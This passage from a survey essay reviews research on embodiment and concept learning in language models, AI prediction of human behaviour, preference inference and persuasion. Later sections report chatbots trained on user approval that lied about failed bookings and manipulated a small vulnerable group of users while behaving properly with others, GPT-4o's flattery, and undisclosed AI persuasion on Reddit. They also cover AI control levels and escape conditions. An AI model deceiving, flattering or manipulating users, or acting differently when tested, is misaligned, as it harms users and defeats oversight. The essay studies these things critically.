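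According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had been trained on images as well as text. They improved most over the older GPT-3.5 and PaLM on questions that people answer much as they answer questions about sight. A question's similarity to those about sight explained 70 per cent of the variation in improvement for OpenAI's models and 26 per cent for Google's. Even ratings of touch improved. But the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and the companies have not published the details. DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text alone, later did about as well as GPT-4, so images may not be the main reason for the improvement.

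Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely describe their movements in text, or understanding movement may require being able to move. If the first explanation is right, more or better text should help. Their main results come from models from 2023 and early 2024, so newer models offer a partial test of this explanation.

### What comes to mind unprompted

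*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, the newest of which, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, predate the leading models of late 2026. It repeated an experiment in which people see an abstract noun and list the first four things that come to mind. For "sympathy", someone might write "hug, friends, joy, sun". A hug can be sensed, friends are social, joy is an inner state, and the sun is only an association.

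Across 293 nouns, the models listed far more associations than people did and far fewer emotions and other inner states. Overall, they mentioned physical and social things about as often as people did, but for different words. The best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.38 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The people answered in German and the models in English, but a second experiment with 235 English words gave almost the same result, 0.37 compared with 0.92. Larger models did no better, and the models' answers resembled one another more than they resembled people's.

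The comparison makes the models look worse than it should, because the figure for people comes from groups of about 30. Let R be the correlation between two groups of N people. If people differ from one another only by chance, the correlation between two individuals is

r = R / (N − (N − 1)R) = 0.924 / (30 − 29 × 0.924) ≈ 0.29,

and the correlation between one individual and a group is √(rR), or about 0.52. A single person would therefore also fall far short of 0.92. But averaging more people brings the result closer to 0.92, while averaging more answers from a model hardly helps. In the first experiment, going from 10 runs to 100 raised the small model Gemma 3 4B only from 0.31 to 0.32. The models' answers differ from people's in a consistent direction.

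Chlapanis and colleagues then had the same models rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities, such as colour, emotion and self-motion. The best model reached 0.76, against an estimated 0.87 for people. The table gives some of the models' correlations with people's answers.

| Model | Listing freely | Rating, all qualities | Senses | Inner states | Social | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
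| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The senses are no longer a weakness for all models. The smallest models rate them poorly, but the best do very well and don't seem to need training on images. Qwen3 8B, trained only on text, scored 0.81, while a model of the same size and family that was also trained on images scored only 0.30.

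The models still do poorly on movement, and larger ones aren't reliably better. However, the study has only one question about movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 on it, which is odd for a model that rates colours and sounds so well, while the much smaller Gemma 3 12B scored 0.69. Some models may have understood "self-motion" differently from the people in the survey, so the low scores are poor evidence that they know little about movement.

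The contrast between listing and rating is more informative. On the 93 words that both tasks share, models reached 78 per cent of the human ceiling when rating but only 32 per cent when listing. A model asked whether "justice" has to do with emotion answers roughly as people do, but when asked what justice brings to mind, it tends to leave emotion out. Chlapanis and colleagues also found that some activity inside two small models tracked people's ratings of inner states. When they strengthened this activity, the models listed more inner states, so the models had at least some of the information but had not been using it.

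An AI asked whether a parent might fear a battery fire would surely say yes. But if asked only to list what buyers want from a battery, it might mention capacity, price and charging time and leave out the risk of fire. Its makers could ask about fear directly, but only if they thought to do so.

The listing task does not test understanding, though. A judge who associates "justice" with courts, laws and scales may understand it well. Training a model to answer as an assistant also accounts for some of the difference, since models without this training listed things somewhat more like those people list.

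Other work suggests that predicting text produces much of the structure of human concepts. In 2025 Ningyu Xu and colleagues had language models infer concepts from descriptions. The models' internal representations predicted people's judgments about concepts and resembled patterns of human brain activity. But as the listing task shows, models may not use concepts the way people do, even if they structure them similarly.

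### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind know that colours can only be seen, and that orange is more like red than like blue. They can't have learned this by looking or touching, so they must have learned most of it through language. The philosopher John Locke had thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. On his view, a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might suppose that "yellow" was the name of their texture.

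Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested what else they learn this way. Twenty people born blind and 20 sighted people sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. The researchers compared which animals each group tended to put together. They also measured how easy each feature is to describe, using an index that is higher when sighted people describe their piles in fewer words and agree on which words to use.

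| Sorted by | Ease of description | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind people did worst on colour, though they should have done best on it if they learned mainly by remembering descriptions. Sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together as white, while blind people formed no such groups. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind. For example, someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings, but not that its breast is red.

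The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that a hippopotamus has fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differs most in shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference sometimes gave a better answer than sight. About 55 per cent of blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish generally do, while most sighted people said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

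Blind people can also infer things about an object's colours when there is a reason for them. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind how many colours various manufactured objects have. For example, a book of fairy tales needs many colours to attract children, but an instruction manual doesn't. Blind individuals' estimates correlated with those of a sighted group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for sighted individuals. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.5 on average with those of both blind and sighted individuals. GPT-4 began its explanation of its answer about manuals with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one, so a model's description of an experience is not evidence that it has had the experience.

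Hauptman and colleagues describe the version of GPT-4 they used, from June 2023, as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues classify a version from about the same time as trained on images. This disagreement is another reason for caution about how much images helped GPT-4.

People can also know a fact about colour without using it much. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which blind people who could say that bananas are yellow still gave colour less weight than sighted people when judging how similar two fruits or vegetables are. This looks like the gap between rating and listing in language models. Someone who has never picked out ripe bananas by colour has less reason to think of their colour, even if she knows it.

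Blind people differ from language models in ways that make it hard to infer from their successes and failures what a model can learn. They have touched fruit, dogs and other people, and *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that their ideas of animals differed most from those of sighted people. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* adds that in people born blind, parts of the brain that normally process sight respond to language, which may give them extra capacity for it. But a model reads far more words than any person hears, and it can get the colour of a polar bear right simply because enough people have written it down.

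### Recognising movements one has never made

Some psychologists have argued that people recognise an action by unconsciously imitating it. In their view, someone watching a guitarist recognises what the finger movements are for because the observer's own brain prepares the same movements. This idea is narrower than Goldman's simulation theory, in which people imagine being in someone else's situation. If the imitation theory is right, someone born without arms should struggle to recognise what other people do with theirs.

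Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested five such people in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016) and concluded that these people did not need imitation, even when the display showed very little. They added three more people in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) and partly revised their conclusion.

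In one task, participants watched longer and longer clips of an actress miming actions, such as cutting with scissors, until they could name the action. The eight people born without arms typically needed a little under a second of video, as did the 27 people in the comparison group.

In another task, the participants saw only 12 moving dots marking the actor's head and main joints. The seven people who had legs but no arms typically recognised 18 of the 20 actions that didn't depend on the arms, about the same as the comparison group's 17. But they typically recognised only 10 of the 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the comparison group. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, all eight people together made one error in 160 attempts.

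So people can recognise ordinary actions without being able to perform them, but having performed them seems to help when the view is poor. The groups were small, and individual results with the dots varied widely. Some of the eight had hands or fingers close to the shoulder, so not all of them lacked experience of grasping.

Faces are more important than arms for understanding people. According to *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, some people born with facial paralysis recognise expressions efficiently although they have never been able to make them. This shows that people can recognise a smile without imitating it. Other people may still use imitation, and those who manage without it may have trained their eyesight to compensate. The people with paralysis have also felt happy, so the result doesn't show whether a system that has never felt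 happy could understand why someone is smiling.

### Two kittens in a carousel

The experiments with blind people and people born without limbs leave open whether a learner has to control its own movements. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested this with ten pairs of kittens raised mostly in the dark. For three hours a day, they put each pair in a lit carousel. One kitten walked in a harness, and its movements turned a beam that carried the other kitten around in a small gondola. Both saw much the same patterns of stripes go by, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

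The researchers then placed each kitten on a narrow bridge, with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked always stepped down on the shallow side, while the carried kittens chose each side about equally often. After two days of moving freely in the light, the carried kittens behaved normally.

A follow-up in 1970 ruled out the possibility that being carried had simply made the kittens timid. Each kitten had one eye uncovered while it walked and the other while it was carried. It later avoided the deep side when it used the eye that had been uncovered during walking, but not when it used the other eye.

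Being carried may also have bored the kittens. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues kept kittens from walking but let some of them watch toy cars race around a track. These kittens learned to judge depth, and so did others that could drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Kittens that had just as much light but less reason to pay attention did not. Attention may therefore have mattered more than walking, though all the kittens could still move their heads, which changes what an animal sees.

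Similar doubts apply to Held's work with people. People wearing prisms that shifted everything to one side learned to correct their aim if they moved their own hands, but not if an experimenter moved their hands for them. Several research groups later found that people could adapt without moving themselves. Controlling one's own movement seems to be an effective way to learn how movement changes what one sees, but it may not be the only way. A model trained on videos is roughly in the position of the carried kitten, although its developers can train it to predict every frame, which forces it to use the images.

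### Which predictions have held up

If a body is necessary, a system without one should make mistakes mainly about bodily experience, and more reading should not correct them. The older models fit the first prediction fairly well. The evidence on the senses goes against the second, because Qwen3 8B rates them well after learning only from text. Ratings of inner states are good too. The strongest remaining evidence that a body is necessary concerns movement, but it comes from only a few questions, and the mistakes may occur because people don't write much about how they move.

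If a simulated body is enough, practice with an avatar should remove a text-trained system's spatial mistakes about people. None of these experiments tested that. The kitten experiment gives it some support, because controlling their own movements helped the kittens judge depth, but they learned about drops, not about other cats.

If no body is needed, mistakes should mostly concern things that people haven't recorded. The improvement in sensory ratings fits this. Blind people's trouble with animal colours may fit too. Colours are easy to describe, but people may seldom mention one that everyone around them can see. This explanation needs testing, because Kim and colleagues know of no evidence that people talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes.

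None of the three views predicted that the models would leave out emotions unless prompted. People have written at length about love, grief and embarrassment, and the models rate such words well when asked, so neither the lack of a body nor a gap in the written record easily explains the omission. The models' training rewards particular kinds of answer, which may affect what they mention as much as what they have learned.

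The results with people and kittens also can't show that a mind could do without a body. Each subject lacked one sense, some limbs or some control over its movements, but had other senses and grew up in the company of others. A mind might develop despite lacking any one of these things, but not if it lacked them all. The text-only models lack every sense, but the studies mostly tested them on words. A model could rate "tired" exactly as people do and still be unable to predict what a tired nurse will do at the end of a night shift.

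## Predicting people, and learning by experimenting on them

A battery company cares more about whether a model can predict what customers will do than about how it rates the word "tired". The company might want to know, for example, whether a leaflet about fire safety would increase sales. It could send the leaflet to a random half of its customers and compare their purchases with everyone else's, or it could describe the trial to a language model and ask for the likely result. Asking the model takes minutes, and researchers have tested how accurate such predictions are.

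### Forecasting results that nobody has published

In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical people along with the experiments' messages and survey questions, and compared its answers with the real ones. The effects it predicted correlated strongly with the real ones but were about twice as large. GPT-4 was therefore better at picking the more effective of two messages than at judging whether either was effective enough to use. Combining its forecasts with people's worked better than using either alone.

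A model may predict a result correctly because it remembers reading it. This is a worry with *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), which tested a system on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers. The system predicted the outcome correctly 78 per cent of the time, and did worse on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Ashokkumar and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 was remembering results in the first version of their study, from 2024. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain the result.

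*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave newer models a harder task. The models read the detailed plans that economists often register before running a trial, then forecast the size of each effect. Vivalt compared these forecasts with the results in papers that came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra missed the reported effect by a median of 0.053 standard deviations. On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15, that would be 0.8 points.

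But most of the treatments had small effects, so always forecasting no effect would also have come fairly close. The table compares the models with two such simple rules.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect, every time | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was about 40 per cent smaller than the better rule's. Some of the remaining error comes from the trials, since even a well-run trial's result differs from the true effect by chance. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this part, GPT-6 Astra's error was less than half the rule's.

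These forecasts are good, but the models had help from the economists' plans. Economists tend to test treatments they have some reason to believe in, and their plans often give the reasons. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. An AI that thought up its own treatments would have no expert's plan to read.

### Right on average, wrong about minorities

A model can forecast the effect of a leaflet correctly and still be wrong about what people think. Suppose customers rate a battery's safety at 5 out of 10, or 6 if they have read the leaflet, while an overly cheerful model predicts 7 and 8. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the true averages without and with the leaflet, and b the model's bias. The model predicts an effect of

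(μ₁ + b) − (μ₀ + b) = μ₁ − μ₀,

which is exactly right, because the bias cancels.

That may be why models do better on experiments than on opinion polls. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate small groups discussing foreign-policy decisions. In five of six comparisons, presenting the problem differently shifted the simulated and human groups' decisions in the same direction. The human experiments were published in 2022, though, so GPT-4o's training data may have included reports of them.

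The bias doesn't cancel out if it differs between the two conditions, and an average effect may hide opposite reactions. A safety leaflet might reassure parents but alarm customers who had never thought about fires. Psychologists call this an interaction, where one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* describes a study that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants and had a success rate of 76 per cent for main effects but only 47 per cent for interactions.

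Averages also hide mistakes about small groups. A model that is off by 20 points for a tenth of the population and right about everyone else is off by only 2 points overall. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. When the models answered as members of particular groups, they estimated those groups' answers less accurately than the survey's overall average did. They did worse on people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and on racial and ethnic minorities.

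The Pew Research Center, which runs opinion polls, found similar problems. Its synthetic surveys were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). In Ashokkumar and colleagues' study, however, GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for Republicans. Ratto found that different models can misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question, so no single correction would fix them all.

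A system built for the purpose did better in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), which measures error by the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted percentages to match the real ones. On questions it had not seen, from families of surveys it had seen, the simulator's error was 4.5 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for using the national figure. It also got the direction of differences between groups right 84 per cent of the time. Records of similar questions apparently help a good deal, but a company with a really new product won't have them.

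Elections are a useful test of prediction because nobody can look up the results in advance. In 14 Senate races in 2026, synthetic polls missed the margin by 8.3 points (root mean square), compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.

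### Copies of particular people

A digital twin is a model that uses detailed information about one person to predict how they would answer new questions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The twins then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The first version of the study reported that the twins matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

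That number sounds more impressive than it is, as the current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, makes it possible to see.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

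Giving everyone the most common answer is already 59.3/79.5, or 75 per cent, as accurate as the people themselves, and it requires no knowledge of any individual. A better measure is how much of the distance from there to the person's own consistency a twin covers:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67.

The best of these twins cover two-thirds of the distance, while twins based only on basic facts such as age and politics cover about a twentieth. So a model can learn a lot about someone's opinions from two hours of conversation and a long questionnaire. But this information did not help it predict what the same people would do in games with real money, where the twins still acted more rationally than people.

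*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for twins based on people's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring by algorithm to sharing misinformation, and compared their answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the humans' at only 0.20 on average, so they accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences between people. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was 0.748 for the twins, 0.746 for a model given only 14 basic facts about each person, and 0.734 for one given no information about them.

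The twins weren't much better as a group. Their average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. The average of ten randomly chosen people is typically off by 0.32 (1/√10), so, as Peng and colleagues point out, the whole population of twins was about as accurate as ten real people. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. They also tended strongly to stick with a preselected option in a famous experiment, but not in a new experiment on the same effect, so the famous one was probably in their training data.

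Newer models probably explain only part of the difference between the two studies, since Peng and colleagues also tried Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interviews, but their twins still had to predict opinions on politics, religion and family from what people had said about their lives. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about things that the 500 questions had not covered. A twin may predict a woman's politics very well but be unable to predict whether she would buy a heavier battery.

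### Predicting the next choice and making one's own

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on what people did in psychology experiments rather than on what they wrote. The training data came from 160 experiments in which 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* In *Nature* in 2025, the researchers reported that the model predicted choices with up to 64 per cent accuracy. It worked for participants whose data it had never seen and in some unfamiliar situations.

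Wei Liu and Nai Ding suspected that Centaur had learned shortcuts, so they changed the text of four tasks to tell the model to choose option A. Centaur kept picking the answers that had been correct in the original tasks. A model that responds so little to its instructions is risky to rely on for predicting the results of a new experiment, where the instructions may be all that has changed. Shortcuts could also explain Centaur's success with new people in familiar tasks. Liu and Ding did not address its success in unfamiliar tasks, which shortcuts explain less easily.

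*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that matters more for replacing people. In most of its tests, Centaur was given everything a participant had done so far and predicted the next choice. For example, a player might choose between two slot machines 100 times. The left one pays more at first, the right one pays more after the fiftieth turn, and the player switches from left to right on turn 56. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the player's last 99 choices, but if the rule is used to play the game, it never switches.

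When Centaur played such a game itself, it often adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. Namazova and colleagues compared its play in that game with a standard mathematical model of learning rather than with people. They did have human data for a second game, and Centaur failed to behave like people in it, even though both kinds of game were in its training data. A company has no record of anyone's earlier choices about a battery that doesn't exist yet, so it would need a model that can behave like a customer from the start.

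*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur could at best be a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people decide. This is a fair objection to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but it matters less if the goal is only good forecasts. Centaur may also help to find theories. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents used it to simulate 25 participants in each experiment they designed, and some of the resulting theories also held for real people.

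Training on behaviour seems to help. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that turning a language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at imitating people, while Centaur, which was trained on human behaviour, did much better even on new tasks. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies it had never seen, its predictions were 26 per cent closer to people's answers than before the training. By contrast, *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) found that larger models did not reliably match human participants better.

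### Customers who are never annoyed

Developers test and train AI agents with user simulators, which also have to behave like customers, such as someone who wants to return a pair of shoes. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real users on the same tasks. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users. Simulated users gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people complained when they had reason to. The automatic score, which uses fixed rules to check whether the agent did the task, was unrelated to how good people thought the agent was.

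The errors go in both directions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Switching simulators changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, which could reverse a comparison between two agents.

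More realistic simulators are possible. In 2025 Tarek Naous and colleagues trained a model on real users' messages so that it would write like a user instead of an assistant. The model was less orderly than a chatbot playing a user, and GPT-4o solved fewer problems when working with it.

An agent can nevertheless learn something useful from simulated users. CollabLLM, a 2025 project by Shirley Wu and colleagues, trained a model with simulated users and rewarded replies that helped later in the conversation, such as a well-chosen question. When 201 real people tried it, their satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher than with the comparison model and they spent 10.4 per cent less time. Simulated users who know what they want but haven't said it yet are apparently realistic enough to teach an agent to ask questions, but if they never get annoyed, the agent can't learn from them to notice when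 it has asked too much.

### The man who keeps eating sweets

Even an AI that predicted everything people do might not know what they want. A man who eats sweets whenever there is a bowl of them in front of him may love sweets, or he may wish he didn't eat them and fail to resist. Either way, the AI would predict that he will empty the bowl. Locking the sweets in a cupboard may seem to show that he wants to stop, but he might do it because he enjoys them more after a wait. He might also say that he wants to stop just because he likes to sound sensible.

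Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this problem is general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018. They divide any explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function R gives the value that the person places on each outcome, and the planner p is the procedure, however flawed, that turns those values into actions. If π is everything the person would do in every situation, an explanation fits when

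p(R) = π.

For any R at all, some planner makes this true. The man could secretly value nothing but stamp collecting, with a planner so faulty that it makes him eat sweets. Three absurd explanations always fit:

- He is perfectly rational, and all he values is doing exactly what he does.
- He values the exact opposite, and always does what is worst by his own values.
- He values nothing, and just behaves this way.

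Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity doesn't rule out the absurd ones. Let K be the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. An absurd explanation needs only a description of the behaviour and a few fixed lines of code, so K(absurd) ≤ K(π) + c, where c is a small constant. Every explanation that fits also produces the behaviour when its planner runs on its reward function, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c′. Together these give

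K(absurd) ≤ K(p, R) + c + c′.

The absurd explanations are therefore almost as short as the simplest one that fits. The true explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which of the man's actions are mistakes.

People usually resolve this ambiguity by making assumptions, such as that someone who swears and starts again has made a mistake, or that regret the next morning is some evidence of what a person wants. People have written down many of these assumptions, so a language model can learn them by reading. But no amount of behaviour can confirm them, and people disagree about some, such as whether a smoker's craving is part of what he wants.

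Two years earlier, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had shown how experiments remove a different kind of ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) assumes that a person always makes the best choices by her own values. Her behaviour in one situation still fits many sets of values, since buying the only battery in the shop reveals very little about what she prefers. But a learner that can choose which situations the person faces needs only a small number of them to infer her values.

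A simple case shows why so few are enough. Suppose the most a driver would pay for an extra 100 kilometres of range is between $0 and $1,024. The learner offers it at $512. If the driver accepts, the next offer is $768, and if she refuses, it is $256. Each answer halves the range of possible prices, so ten offers determine hers to within a dollar. Some ambiguity always remains, because doubling the value she places on every outcome, or adding the same amount to each, would not change any of her choices. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial for that reason.

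Their result still depends on the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann question. People's willingness to pay often depends on the first price they see. If this is true of the driver, ten offers will produce an exact figure, but starting the offers at $100 would have produced a different one. To correct for that, the learner needs to know how people go wrong, which the choices alone don't reveal. The offers might also change what she wants, and some AI systems try to change what people want.

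### A trial with 77,000 people

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran one of the largest trials of AI persuasion. Their three experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. They measured how much people agreed with a statement and compared those a model had tried to persuade with a control group.

Tailoring the argument to personal information about the listener added less than one percentage point on average. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked better, as did learning from earlier attempts. The researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

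So the system learned something from records of what had changed people's minds that it hadn't learned from its general training text, or at least hadn't used. The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, and in the most persuasive set-up about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate. However, the participants had agreed to take part and were paid to pay attention, so the same chatbot might be much less persuasive to someone who can close the window.

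### What a thumbs-up rewards

A company that trains a chatbot on its users' approval is also experimenting on them, because it tries out replies and keeps the ones they like. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this kind of training with simulated users who rated a chatbot's replies. The chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. It also learned to encourage harmful habits in users who responded well to encouragement.

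In one version, only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate. The chatbot learned to recognise them from what they wrote and to manipulate them, while behaving properly with the rest. A tester could easily miss this, because 50 randomly chosen users have about a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of the vulnerable ones. Language models played the users, so the experiment shows what this kind of training rewards, but not how often real people would be manipulated.

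Something milder happened with real people in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other parts of the training that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave the trial more weight. A thumbs-up is ambiguous in the same way as the empty bowl of sweets, because the answer may have helped the user or merely pleased them.

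### Arguing with people who did not know

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used a Reddit forum where members post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a point to anyone who does. The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one condition, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

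According to a draft of the results, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. They objected that members had come to argue with people, that nobody had consented, and that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". In their instructions to one of the models, the researchers had falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

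The researchers answered that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, that a person had checked each comment before it was posted, and that society needs to know how persuasive AI is in realistic conditions. Their university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish, so other scientists can't properly check the result. Some of the "human" comments used for comparison may also have come from other people's bots.

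The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question without deceiving anyone. It took existing posts from the forum, had its models write replies, and showed these to paid evaluators alongside human replies. That design avoids the consent problem but measures something slightly different, because an evaluator judging an argument about someone else's opinion has less to lose by being persuaded than a person who has just defended their own opinion in public.

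## What restricting an AI's contact with the world costs and protects

The Zurich researchers let language models argue with strangers who didn't know they were talking to an AI, while OpenAI showed its models' replies only to paid evaluators. Both groups learned something about persuasion. The makers of the sealed AI that designs batteries must also decide how much access it should have to laboratories, customers and the internet.

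### Six levels of access

| Access | What the AI can learn | What can go wrong | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed simulation | What follows from the rules its programmers wrote | The rules are wrong, so the battery fails | Engineers who build and test the design |
| Reading records | Whatever past measurements and writings settle | It mistakes a correlation for a cause, or learns how to mislead people | Whoever selects the records |
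| Answering questions | Nothing more, unless someone later adds the outcomes to its records | People act on a wrong or self-fulfilling answer | The person who asked |
| Proposing experiments that people run | Causes and effects, one round at a time | A proposal looks harmless but isn't | Scientists, before each experiment |
| Running approved experiments | The same, but faster and in more detail | Reviewers approve out of habit, or the machines do something nobody foresaw | Reviewers beforehand, monitors during the run |
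| Acting freely | How things and people respond to anything it does | It does harm before anyone notices | Mostly users, auditors and courts, afterwards |

An AI takes in information by reading and influences the world by answering, and a developer can restrict either without the other. Even the sealed AI has some influence, because somebody eventually reads its designs. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that any AI in an isolated computer can still affect the world through the people who operate it.

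### An AI that predicts and does not act

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, wants to keep AI at the middle levels. He and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. They argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, an ability to act, and goals. An AI has a goal if it prefers some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. The Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to give the probability that an answer is true.

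One part of the system generates possible causes for what people have observed, and another uses those causes to answer questions. The system treats what people write as evidence rather than fact. For example, it learns from a sales brochure only that a manufacturer claimed a battery lasts ten years, and then estimates how likely the claim is to be true.

The AI can also propose experiments for people to run. It favours those with the highest expected information gain,

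gain = H(causes) − average of H(causes | result),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a cell keeps failing, and a cracked electrode and a leaking seal are equally likely causes, so H is 1 bit. A test that comes out the same way in both cases gains nothing. If leaking cells lose weight 90 per cent of the time and cracked ones 10 per cent, weighing the cell gains about 0.53 bits on average. People do the weighing and add the result to the data, and the cycle starts again.

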